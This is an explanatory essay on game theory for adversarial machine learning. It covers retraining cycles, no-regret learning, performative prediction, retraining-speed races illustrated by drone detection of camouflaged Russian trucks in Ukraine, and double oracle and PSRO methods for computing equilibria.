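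Real classifiers make mistakes, which would complicate the planning algorithms. In the model of Udupa and colleagues, a sensor that the attacker has not jammed always gives the same reading in the same situation. In the decoy models, the attacker never recognizes a decoy in advance. A plan meant to be certain to work could not rely on a decoy that fooled a drone's software 60% of the time. To apply the two-sensor calculations to Russia's striped trucks, an analyst would need to know the detection rate for each combination of paint and sensor, and what each army believed those rates to be.

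### Can a hypergame explain anything?

Beliefs are hard to observe, and an analyst who can choose them freely can explain almost any outcome. In the secret-detector example, detection rates range from 0.2 to 0.9 across the four levels with the same equipment. Historical studies are especially vulnerable to this problem because the analyst already knows the result and can look for beliefs that make it seem rational.

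Sasaki (2014), in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames*, raises two further problems. Players may not choose equilibrium moves even in the game they think they are playing, and there is no clear reason to stop at any particular level of beliefs about beliefs. Sasaki therefore requires only that each move be a best response to the moves the player expects from others, that those expected moves be best responses in turn, and so on without end. The calculation becomes manageable if, from some level on, everyone in the chain of beliefs takes the same game to be common knowledge.

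This rule predicts that an attacker who believes the defender has only a thermal detector will choose the heat screen, and that a defender who knows this will choose the visual detector. But if both sides know about both detectors, the rule excludes no moves, because all four belong to the game's cycle of best responses. Reliable predictions therefore require good evidence about what each side believes.

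An opponent's behavior provides some of that evidence. A defender who sees heat screens on every vehicle can infer that the attacker probably does not know about the visual detector. Kovach and colleagues describe methods by Gharesifard and Cortés in which players correct their beliefs whenever an opponent makes an unexpected move, although the corrected beliefs may contradict one another. But the attacker can mislead a defender who learns this way, as in the games with feigned payoffs. For example, the attacker could send a few cheap vehicles with heat screens and then paint the valuable ones. A defender who can't rule this out can return to the equilibrium mix, which gives 0.582 at all four levels.

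## When repeated adaptation settles and when it cycles

Few real players calculate an equilibrium. Most respond to the opponent's last move, as drone developers would by retraining on pictures of striped trucks. Repeated responses of this kind may settle at an equilibrium or cycle around it forever.

### Why alternating training overshoots

Balcan and colleagues studied a linear classifier whose defender and attacker take turns giving their best responses. Consider a feature that averages 0.1 for objects labeled +1 and −0.1 for objects labeled −1, and suppose the attacker can change it by up to 0.3. High values point to +1, so the first classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The players then proceed as follows:

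1. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.3 on every +1 object and raises it by 0.3 on every −1 object. The average for +1 objects falls from 0.1 to −0.2.
2. The defender retrains on the altered objects. Low values now point to +1, so the weight turns negative.
3. The attacker starts again from unaltered objects and pushes the feature the other way. The average for +1 objects is now 0.4.
4. The defender retrains, the weight turns positive, and the attacker returns to step 1.

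Balcan and colleagues proved that if a feature's average is smaller than the budget, a positive weight in one round is followed by a negative or zero weight in the next, and a negative weight by a positive or zero one. Training could still settle if these weights shrank to zero, but the researchers also proved that they do not if there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

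The game's only equilibrium classifier, by contrast, gives these features zero weight. In equilibrium, the attacker in the example would shift the feature by 0.1, making it average zero in both classes. Alternating training doesn't reach this equilibrium because the attacker's best response to any nonzero weight is to shift the feature by the full 0.3. Training on earlier rounds as well as the latest one would help. A defender who trained on the first three rounds together would give the feature no weight, because its altered averages in those rounds, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.2, add up to zero.

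Besides their test on artificial data, Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 64/255. After ten rounds, alternating training had a robust accuracy of about 20%, compared with about 80% for training directly on the worst-case loss. The classifier's weights also changed almost three times as much from round to round under alternating training. When the attacker's limit was 96/255, robust accuracy was 0% with alternating training and about 50% with the direct method. At 128/255, both methods failed completely.

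In these tests the defender took five gradient steps per round. With only one step, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by about 10 points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. The classifier became less robust as the defender adapted more fully to the latest attack. Adversarial training may work for neural networks partly because it adjusts the weights only slightly after each batch of attacks.

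### Regret and the average

A player's regret is the average payoff that the best single strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus the average payoff the player actually earned. Suppose the best responses in the two-sensor game cycle through four stages of equal length. Detection then averages (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8)/4 = 0.575. The attacker uses each disguise half the time, so a defender who always flew the thermal detector would have averaged 0.6, and the defender's regret is 0.6 − 0.575 = 0.025. The attacker could have held detection to 0.5 by always painting, so the attacker's regret is 0.575 − 0.5 = 0.075.

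These two numbers also measure how far the players' average strategies are from equilibrium. The defender could get 0.6 against the attacker's average mix, and the attacker could hold detection to 0.5 against the defender's average mix. The value of the game, 0.582, lies between these two payoffs, and the gap of 0.1 between them is the sum of the two regrets. If both regrets fall to zero, the gap closes and the average strategies approach equilibrium.

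A learning rule has "no regret" if it drives a player's regret to zero whatever the opponent does. In multiplicative weights, a well-known example, the player multiplies the probability of each move j by exp(η × payoff of j) after each round, where η is a small step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Moves that would have done well become more likely, but the player never jumps to the best response.

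Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, asked whether the strategies themselves also settle when both players learn this way. They studied a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, in the idealized case where players adjust continuously. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every move, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof finds a quantity that never changes during play. For multiplicative weights in the two-sensor game, with p the probability of the visual detector and q the probability of paint, it is

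(4/11) log p + (7/11) log(1 − p) + (5/11) log q + (6/11) log(1 − q)

This expression is largest at the equilibrium, p = 4/11 and q = 5/11. Because its value stays constant as the players adapt, players who start anywhere else circle the equilibrium and never reach it. If the defender starts with p = 0.9 and the attacker with q = 0.5, p swings between about 0.02 and 0.90. The chance of detection swings between about 0.39 and 0.75, with a long-run average of 0.582.

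That average is enough for a defender who fields one model at a time only if every day matters equally. An attacker who notices that detection has fallen to 0.39 can send the most valuable convoy then. The defender could get the equilibrium result every day by drawing at random from all the strategies used so far, but this requires keeping the old models in service and hiding each draw.

Updating in separate rounds makes the swings worse. In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras (2020) proved that under multiplicative weights with a small fixed step size, play can start arbitrarily close to a mixed equilibrium and still reach a state in which each side uses a single move almost all the time. The players stay there for long periods, escape and later get stuck again. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a randomized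 version of the rule. In the two-sensor game, such play would bring back detection rates close to 0.2 and 0.9.

A small change to the rule removes the cycle. In the "optimistic" version, each player counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before it, which amounts to assuming that the latest trend will continue. When both players do this in a zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium, their strategies converge to it, but a defender cannot make an attacker adopt the rule. Cai, Kroer and colleagues also found games in which convergence is arbitrarily slow (*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, 2024). *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) notes that an earlier guarantee of fast convergence weakens as the smallest probability in the equilibrium shrinks. Cheung and Piliouras showed that the optimistic rule is chaotic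 in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff.

### How strongly the data react

*Performative Prediction* models how far the data move when the defender changes the model, without modeling the attacker's reasoning. A model is stable if retraining on the data that result from deploying it gives the same model. A stable model is not necessarily the optimal one, which has the lowest loss once the data have reacted to it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares a stable model to a Nash equilibrium and an optimal one to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

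Three numbers determine whether retraining must settle. Let k be the furthest the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit, m the smallest curvature of the loss, and b the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the data or the settings. Each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most kb/m. If

kb/m < 1

the distance to the stable model shrinks every time, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. High curvature helps because it keeps the best model from moving far when the data change a little.

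The simplest example has one setting θ, which is also the model's prediction, and an outcome y = 1 + kθ. With squared loss, b equals m, so only the size of k matters. The best model for the latest data is 1 + kθ, and the stable one is θ = 1/(1 − k). *Performative Prediction* uses a positive k, but a negative one is more like an attacker, since a higher prediction then lowers the outcome. Starting from θ = 0, the successive models are:

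| Model | k = −0.5 | k = −1 | k = −1.2 | k = −1.2, trained on all past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0 | −0.488 | 0.448 |
| 6 | 0.688 | 1 | 1.586 | 0.451 |

With k = −0.5, each error is half the previous one and the models approach 2/3. With k = −1, they alternate between 0 and 1 forever, although θ = 1/2 would be stable. With k = −1.2, they move further from the stable point each time. If the outcome had to stay between 0 and 1, as a probability does, this last sequence would also end up alternating between 0 and 1. Real features and scores have limits too, so retraining that would otherwise diverge would usually end in a bounded cycle.

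The cost of manipulation affects how strongly the data react. The insurer in the earlier example, who predicts a customer's expenses from a self-reported figure, refits the weight w to each new report, which gives

next w = 1 + w²/γ

where γ is the customer's cost of misreporting. With γ = 1, as before, the weights keep growing. With γ = 8 they are 1, 1.125, 1.158 and 1.168, and they approach 1.172, at which the prediction is exactly right. Starting from w = 1, refitting settles whenever γ is at least 4. This is also the level above which an insurer with perfect foresight could remove the whole loss, so expensive manipulation lets plain retraining do the work of foresight.

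*Performative Prediction* tested the theoretical condition for retraining to settle in a simulation with data on 18,357 borrowers, who could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. Only one of the reaction strengths tested, k = 0.01, met the condition, so retraining can sometimes settle without meeting it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can settle without a convex loss, under a different assumption about how the data change in response to the model.

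A defender can try to meet the condition by penalizing large weights more heavily, which raises m, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove desirable equilibria. They also proved that once kb/m exceeds 1 by an amount comparable to the error the defender will tolerate, finding an approximately stable model by any method, not just retraining, is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no fast algorithm is known. This is true even with squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the model's settings.

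### Remembering more than the last round

In the last column of the table, the defender trains on all past data instead of the latest batch and reaches the stable model, about 0.455, even though k = −1.2. Each new batch has less influence as the history grows, so the overshooting dies out.

Retraining on all past outcomes helps even when no single model is stable. In another example from *Performative Prediction*, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1, and each is wrong by 1. If the model is retrained on all past outcomes, its predictions approach 1/2. The outcome keeps switching, but the squared error falls from 1 to about 1/4.

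*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that if a defender updates by a no-regret rule and then draws at random from all the models produced so far, the mixture is approximately stable. No single model would have had a lower loss than the mixture on the same data by more than the average regret. The proof makes no assumption about how the data change in response to the models. For strongly convex losses, training on all past data is a no-regret rule, and the average regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T after T rounds.

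The theorem requires a rule that keeps regret low even when the attacker sees each choice before replying. Such rules exist for convex losses, but not when the defender must pick one of two detectors. If the attacker in the two-sensor game sees which detector has been drawn, it can always choose the disguise that works against that detector. The defender can then always see afterwards that one of the detectors would have found more of those vehicles, so no mixture is stable. Stability guarantees only that retraining would not reduce the loss, not that the loss is low.

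### Settling, cycling and lasting advantage

According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, continuous learning in a zero-sum game can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is in pure strategies. In other games, the players gradually drop the moves that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) finds cycles in a large class of games without convex payoffs too, the kind that arise with neural networks.

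Settling therefore does not always help the defender. The new paint from the hypergame example stops the cycle because painting is then better than the heat screen against either detector. Detection stays at 0.3, and retraining on the same sensors will not remove the attacker's advantage.

The defender's remaining option is a new move, such as the radar from the same example, which the attacker might answer with the net that defeats only radar. If each invention stays in use, the predictions are:

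| Latest invention | Value of the game | Predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.582 | Cycle through both detectors and both disguises |
| Attacker's new paint | 0.3 | Settles on thermal detector against paint |
| Defender's radar | 0.7 | Defender settles on radar, and the choice of disguise no longer matters |
| Attacker's net | 0.482 | Cycle between radar and thermal detector, and between paint and net |

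Each prediction is correct for its own list of moves, and each newly invented move changes both the detection rate and whether play settles. Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume a fixed, finite list. *Performative Prediction* likewise assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the defender deploys it, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that the environment in this framework has no memory. A regular cycle like the one in the repeated spam game, where old words came back into use every second round, needs such a fixed list. Spammers who can hide text from the reader, or armies that can design a new paint, do not have to go back to an old move, so the theorems describe their contests only between one invention and the next.

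## Retraining speed against adaptation speed in military systems

In most models of repeated retraining, the two sides take turns, but real opponents update at their own pace. If an army repaints its trucks once a month, a drone developer who retrains every day will nearly always have made the most recent update, while one who needs three months rarely will.

### The slower side leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, proved that how fast each side adapts relative to the other can determine which one leads in a Stackelberg game. In their example, an email provider retrains its filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. A message designed to beat the current filter soon stops working because the provider retrains on it. The spammer should choose the message that will do best after the filter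 has reacted, as a Stackelberg leader does. If the provider leaves a filter in place for months, spammers have time to find the best message against it, and the provider becomes the leader.

Let μ be the attacker's choice and θ*(μ) the model the defender reaches by retraining on the resulting data. If the defender updates many times between two of the attacker's moves, the model is close to θ*(μ) for most of that period. The attacker's loss therefore depends on μ and θ*(μ), and hardly at all on the model that was in use when the attacker chose μ. An attacker who learns to keep this loss low ends up at the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the attacker leads. If the attacker instead moves many times between the defender's updates, the defender becomes the leader for the same reason.

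A defender that retrains faster than attackers adapt needs only ordinary retraining on current data. A slower defender has to field a series of slightly different models, wait for attackers to finish adapting to each one, and compare the results. Under the bound from Zrnic and colleagues, halving the average excess loss this way can take 16 times as many models.

Following can be better for both sides. In one of their examples, the defender predicts an outcome by multiplying a feature by a weight θ. The correct weight for honest data is 1, and attackers can add up to 2 to the feature to raise their predictions. If they add μ, the defender's best weight is 1/(1 + μ²), and the average prediction rises by μ/(1 + μ²). The results are:

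| | Attackers add | Defender's weight | Rise in average prediction | Defender's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attackers lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Attackers who lead limit their change to the feature, because a larger change would make the defender rely on that feature less. The benefit of this order disappears if the defender can also subtract a constant from every prediction, which cancels the change completely whoever leads. Zrnic and colleagues proved that neither side does worse under logistic regression either when the attackers lead, but in some of their simulations the order made no difference.

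In war the two sides' aims are almost directly opposed, so each wants to update faster than the other. The attacker can also choose when to update, whereas the theorem assumes the attacker updates at a fixed pace. In the simulations, the faster side updated 100 or 200 times for each update by the slower side. An army is unlikely to achieve that ratio when every update needs newly labeled images.

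A defender that retrains quickly is also easy to manipulate. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then log back on. An army could similarly repaint a few of its green trucks to make its opponent retrain.

### The two-sensor game as a race

In the two-sensor game, suppose the attacker needs time A to answer a new detector and the defender needs time D to answer a new disguise. Each side changes all its equipment at once. One full cycle is then:

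| Situation | Detection | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detector against heat screens | 0.9 | A, until the attacker changes to paint |
| Visual detector against paint | 0.2 | D, until the defender changes to thermal |
| Thermal detector against paint | 0.8 | A, until the attacker changes to heat screens |
| Thermal detector against heat screens | 0.4 | D, until the defender changes to visual |

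Detection averages 0.85 while the attacker is catching up and 0.3 while the defender is. Over the whole cycle the average is

(0.3D + 0.85A)/(D + A)

If the attacker needs 12 days, the defender's results are:

| Defender's delay | Average detection |
|---|---|
| 36 days | 0.44 |
| 24 days | 0.48 |
| 12 days | 0.575 |
| 6 days | 0.67 |
| 4 days | 0.71 |
| 1 day | 0.81 |

Cutting a day from the delay raises average detection more when the delay is already short. The gain is 0.003 for a 36-day delay and 0.012 for a 12-day delay. A program that slightly shortens a very long delay will therefore see little benefit at first.

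The fixed random mix guarantees 0.582 without any retraining. Chasing the attacker beats it only if A is more than about 1.05 times D, so a defender who is only as fast as the attacker should not chase. A defender with a fleet can produce the mix by fitting visual detectors to 4 of every 11 drones and thermal detectors to the rest, as long as the attacker cannot tell which kind is coming.

A side that is much slower than its opponent would do better with a fixed choice. If D is more than 4.5 times A, adapting gives the defender less than the 0.4 it would get by always using the thermal detector. If A is more than 10 times D, the attacker would do better to paint every vehicle permanently, which limits detection to 0.8. Each side would make the same choice as leader in the original game, and the slower side is the one that leads, as in Zrnic and colleagues' theorem.

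The delay D can also change over time. Once the defender has working visual and thermal models, it can return to either one without retraining, so D is mostly the time it takes to notice the change and switch. If the attacker adopts a new disguise, the defender faces the full delay again.

### Resetting without knowing whether it is necessary

The race assumes that each side knows when the other has changed. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) removes this assumption. Two players compete for a resource, such as a server, and either can take control at any moment, at a cost. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who had control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving. For a classifier, the attacker has control while a disguise works, and the defender's move is to retrain.

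Suppose the defender moves every d days and the attacker every a days, starting at random times, with d no greater than a. The attacker moves during a fraction d/a of the defender's intervals and then holds the resource for half an interval on average. The attacker's share of the time is therefore d/(2a). If a move costs the defender k_D days of control and the attacker k_A, with k_D below k_A, the equilibrium is

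d = 2k_A and a = 2k_A²/k_D

If each move costs the defender the equivalent of 2 days of control and the attacker 6, the defender moves every 12 days and the attacker every 36. The attacker has control one-sixth of the time, but its move costs equal that share, so its score is zero. The defender has control five-sixths of the time and its move costs are also one-sixth, so its score is 2/3.

The defender can do better by committing to a slightly faster schedule. If the defender resets every 11 days, each move gives the attacker an average of 5.5 days of control but costs 6, so the attacker drops out. The defender's score rises to 1 − 2/11, or about 0.82. If the two players' costs are swapped, the defender's equilibrium score is zero. The swapped case may be closer to the position of a drone developer who has to label thousands of images to respond to a new coat of paint.

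A regular schedule also fails if the attacker learns when the last reset was. The attacker can then move just after each reset and keep control for nearly the whole 11 days. Van Dijk and colleagues show that exponentially distributed intervals prevent this, because the attacker can't use the time since the last reset to predict the next one. In their experiments, a fixed wait followed by a random one worked even better.

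*Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) studies a defender who notices some of an attacker's attempts to take over a computer system. The defender's best policy is to reset the system once the estimated probability that the attacker has control passes a threshold, rather than on a fixed schedule. For example, if each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, three attempts since the last reset raise this probability to about 49%, so a defender with a 45% threshold would reset after the third.

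In both models a reset always restores control, but actual retraining does so only if the training data include the current disguise or something similar. A developer who retrains every 11 days on old pictures of green trucks uses resources each time, yet the classifier may get no better at detecting striped ones.

### Reacting instead of predicting

A defender who waits for attacks and learns from them can do almost as well as one who plans ahead. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) model a defender who divides a budget among the possible steps of an attack, such as breaking into a web server and then a database. Spending on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. The defender begins without knowing which steps exist or what the attacker wants, and after each attack moves some of the budget toward the steps the attacker used.

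They compare this with the best fixed division of the budget, chosen with full knowledge of the system. With n possible steps of equal difficulty (each costing the attacker one unit per unit of budget spent on it), the attacker's average profit over T attacks is higher against the reactive defender by at most

B√(log n/2T) + B(log n + 1)/T

For 10 steps, this is 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and less than 4% after 1,000. The result holds even if the attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget before each attack.

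A reactive defender can also do better than a planner who guesses wrong. If a program has five equally serious flaws and attackers know of only one, a planner divides effort among all five, while a reactive defender concentrates on the one attackers use. But Barth and colleagues warn against overreacting to the latest attack, and recommend considering all past attacks while giving older ones exponentially less weight. The defender in the two-sensor race instead switches every drone to counter the latest disguise.

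Their result requires the defender to see the attacks, survive them and move its budget freely. A defender can survive a supply truck getting through, but may not survive a missile reaching a city. Moving the budget may also be difficult, since replacing a drone's camera with a thermal one is much harder than changing its software. Seeing the attacks may be the hardest condition to meet, because a truck that the software overlooks may leave no record.

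### Where the time goes

The first part of a defender's delay is the time it takes to notice the problem. Suppose ten trucks pass each day and a new paint cuts detections from nine to two. The defender may conclude that traffic has fallen. The attacker can count the trucks that fail to return, but cannot always tell whether software or a person found them.

Human operators make failures easier to notice, since a person can recognize a striped truck that the software misses. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian military technology program, says that a human always authorizes drone strikes. But the article also says the US-made Hornet drone could let one operator oversee several drones at once, which would leave less time to notice what each has missed. Pictures on social media gave away the striped trucks' disguise.

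Next, the developer needs pictures, and Ukraine has a very large supply of combat footage. DroneXL (2026) describes a Ukrainian program, reported in March, that lets partner companies train models on Defense Ministry data while the ministry keeps control of the data. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence will train models on 500,000 hours of video. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in September Ukraine was opening its data to up to 12 British companies. These archives help a model recognize ordinary trucks under many conditions, but footage from before the stripes appeared is unlikely to show striped trucks. Even new footage may contain hundreds of nearly identical frames of the same truck.

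Someone then has to label the pictures. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* draws on interviews with more than a dozen AI developers, drone makers and military insiders. One developer said the difficulty was getting enough properly labeled and cleaned data rather than enough raw data, and that labeling, cleaning and training took the most time and money. Li and Vorobeychik similarly consider repeated retraining a weak defense for spam filters because attackers adapt quickly and labeling is expensive. Paying large numbers of outsiders to label data also gives an attacker a chance to corrupt it.

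Li and Vorobeychik propose RAD, a form of adversarial training that simulates attacks in advance and adds each round of them to the training data. If the process converges, the result minimizes an upper bound on the loss under attack. The simulated examples keep the labels of the originals, so nobody has to label them. A drone developer could likewise add stripes to existing pictures of trucks by computer. This shortens the delay only if the simulated patterns are close enough to the ones the attacker eventually uses.

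CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, partly so that they can retrain and update them quickly. These models also run on the small, cheap chips that drones carry. But the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still relied on people to modify and train their models for new environments.

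Switching to thermal cameras may avoid some of this work. Paint would not affect them, according to a report summarized by UNITED24 Media. The switch is quick only if the defender's drones already carry thermal cameras and a model trained to use them.

The new model also needs testing before use, apart from any legal review. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained to find military buses should not also flag school buses. A model that has learned to accept unfamiliar paint might make this mistake. The race formula includes only detections, so a developer would score better by skipping this test.

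Finally, the model has to reach the drones. A one-way attack drone can carry the latest model when it leaves the workshop, but drones already in storage keep the old one until someone updates them. A half-finished update can have advantages. If half the drones still use the visual detector and half have changed to thermal, they find 50% of painted vehicles and 65% of heat-screened ones. Before the update, they found only 20% of painted vehicles, and after completing it they would find only 40% of heat-screened ones.

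### Measured and claimed speeds

The published evidence on each side's speed is mostly descriptive:

| Subject | What the source reports | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New Russian paint patterns | At least two within days | Photographs |
| Pictures needed for retraining | Thousands | Estimate by Todd Humphreys |
| Slowest stages of development | Labeling, cleaning and training | Developer interview |
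| Retraining small models | Quick, with no time given | CSIS's account of the industry's approach |
| Ukraine's response to new camouflage | "Continuously adapting" | Brave1 statement, without details |

None of these is a measurement of the time between a disguise first working and a retrained model defeating it. DroneXL reports that Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country must outperform Russia "in every technological cycle", a goal that does not specify how long a cycle lasts. Brave1 has a military reason to withhold such figures, since Russia could use them to estimate how long a new pattern is likely to remain effective.

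The photographs do not show how quickly Russia adapts either. Newdick described both straight and swirling patterns in one of the first reports, so different units may have painted their trucks differently, although RFE/RL suggests that the swirls may have developed from the earlier zebra stripes. A new pattern would count as a Russian adaptation only if it followed an improvement in Ukrainian detection and appeared on a large share of the trucks.

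In an older example, pictures from 2023 showed Russian aircraft with tires on their wings. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty recognizing planes disguised this way. The remark confirms that a cheap disguise can work, but again doesn't include how long it took anyone to retrain a model against it.

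## Computing equilibria: double oracle and population methods

A defender who cannot update faster than the attacker can fall back on the equilibrium mix, which works without retraining. In the two-sensor game, two short equations give that mix. For real classifiers, the payoff table is too large to write down. A square patch of 256 by 256 pixels, with three color values of 256 levels each, can take 2^1,572,864 forms, a number with about 473,000 digits. The table would also need a row for every possible setting of the defender's network weights.

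An equilibrium often uses only a few of the available moves. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) studied a robot that crosses a building while an opponent hides a sensor to watch it. In one example, the opponent had 32 possible placements, but the best mix put 99% of the probability on four of them. The difficulty is finding the useful moves without listing all the rest.

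### The double oracle algorithm

An oracle, in this field, is a procedure that finds a player's best response to a given mix of the opponent's moves. For the robot it is an ordinary route-finding program, which looks for the path with the lowest expected exposure. The double oracle algorithm of McMahan and colleagues uses one oracle for each player:

1. Start with a small game in which each player has only one or a few moves.
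2. Solve the small game, which gives an equilibrium mix for each player.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mix, searching all the moves of the full game.
4. Add these responses to the small game and go back to step 2. Stop when neither response does better than the moves already there.

Each round also gives two bounds on the value of the full game. The attacker's best response shows how low detection can fall against the defender's current mix, so the defender can guarantee at least that much. The defender's best response shows how high detection can rise against the attacker's current mix, so the attacker can hold it to that level. Starting from the visual detector and paint, the two-sensor game takes three rounds:

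| Round | Moves in the small game | Solution | Attacker's best response (lower bound) | Defender's best response (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visual; paint | Visual against paint | Paint, 0.2 | Thermal, 0.8 |
| 2 | Visual, thermal; paint | Thermal against paint | Heat screen, 0.4 | Thermal, 0.8 |
| 3 | Visual, thermal; paint, heat screen | Visual with probability 4/11, paint with probability 5/11 | Either, 0.582 | Either, 0.582 |

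In the third round the bounds meet, so the mix is an exact equilibrium.

The algorithm saved no work here because the small game grew into the full one. It would save work if the attacker also had a hundred poor disguises, each caught at least 60% of the time by either detector. None of them would ever be a best response, so the algorithm would finish in the same three rounds without adding them to the table.

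On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the double oracle algorithm took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds. Solving the whole problem as one linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory. On a smaller map with 32 placements, double oracle took 1.9 seconds and the linear program took 56.8 seconds. Double oracle spent at least 90% of its running time finding the robot's best responses. This matters for image classifiers, where a single best response can take days to compute.

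### When the algorithm converges

In a finite game the algorithm must stop, because every round before the last adds a new move and there are only finitely many. When it stops, neither player can gain by switching moves, so the result is an equilibrium of the full game. In the worst case it adds every move before stopping. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example, since its only equilibrium uses all three moves.

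Network weights and pixel values vary continuously, so each player has infinitely many moves. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) proved in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* that the algorithm still finds an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game if the payoff is continuous and each player's set of moves is compact. For any tolerance above zero, it needs finitely many rounds, and the equilibrium it finds uses finitely many moves. The gap between the bounds on the game's value may widen from one round to the next, but every bound remains valid, so the defender can keep the best ones. Adversarial training with bounded weights, a perturbation budget and a smooth loss meets these conditions. A loss that counts errors does not meet them because, as in the Nash prediction game, it is not continuous.

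Both results assume that the oracles find true best responses. If the attacker's oracle misses an attack, the algorithm can overstate the defender's guarantee. Suppose that oracle overlooks the heat screen in round 2 of the two-sensor game. The algorithm then finds no improvement for either side and stops with the thermal detector and an apparent guarantee of 0.8, when the true figure is 0.4. If the defender's oracle instead overlooks the thermal detector in round 1, the algorithm stops with the visual detector and a guarantee of 0.2, which is correct but much lower than necessary.

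*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes a more modest interpretation. If neither oracle finds an improvement with the computing power available, the result is a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning that either player might still have a better strategy that the search didn't find.

### Trained networks as best responses

Lanctot and colleagues' policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method extends the double oracle algorithm to games in which each move is a whole policy, such as a way of playing poker. The oracle is a neural network that learns by trial and error against a fixed mix of opponents. PSRO estimates the payoffs in the small game by simulation. For a classifier, each entry in the payoff table would be the result of testing one network on images altered by one attack. With 20 networks and 20 attacks, the table has 400 entries,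 and adding one of each requires 41 new tests.

Population methods, such as double oracle, keep a growing collection of strategies for each side. They differ mainly in which opponents a new strategy trains against. Training against only the latest opponent produces the cycle of repainting and retraining. Fictitious play trains against all earlier opponents equally, which keeps the defender from forgetting old attacks but spends effort on obsolete ones. Fictitious play converged much more slowly than double oracle in the numerical examples of Adam and colleagues.

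The double oracle algorithm trains against the equilibrium mix of the small game, which may give some opponents a probability of zero, so a network trained this way may do badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every opponent in the collection some minimum probability. They also warn that if the game is not zero-sum, as when false alarms hurt only the defender, the new strategies may suit one equilibrium and fail in another.

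Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that no rule for choosing opponents is always efficient if it uses only the payoffs in the small game. For any such rule, there is a game with 100 moves per player in which the method either adds all of them or never reaches equilibrium. This can happen even when the equilibrium uses only five moves and a better rule would find it within seven additions. However, the better rule needs payoffs from the full game, which are unavailable in practice.

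### Measuring what an opponent could still gain

Exploitability is the total the players could gain by switching to their best responses. In round 2 of the two-sensor game, the attacker could lower detection from 0.8 to 0.4 and the defender could gain nothing, so the exploitability is 0.4. It equals the gap between the two bounds and is zero only at an equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole collection of strategies. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability of any mix that the collection allows. In round 2 the defender already has both detectors and could guarantee 0.582 by using them in the equilibrium proportions. The attacker has only paint, against which the defender could get 0.8. The population exploitability, totaled over both players, is therefore about 0.8 − 0.582 = 0.218, much less than the 0.4 of the small game's own solution.

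Global PSRO trains several candidate strategies in each round, estimates how much each would reduce population exploitability, and keeps the best. On benchmark games, it came closer to equilibrium than earlier versions of PSRO with the same amount of simulated play. None of the tests involved image classification.

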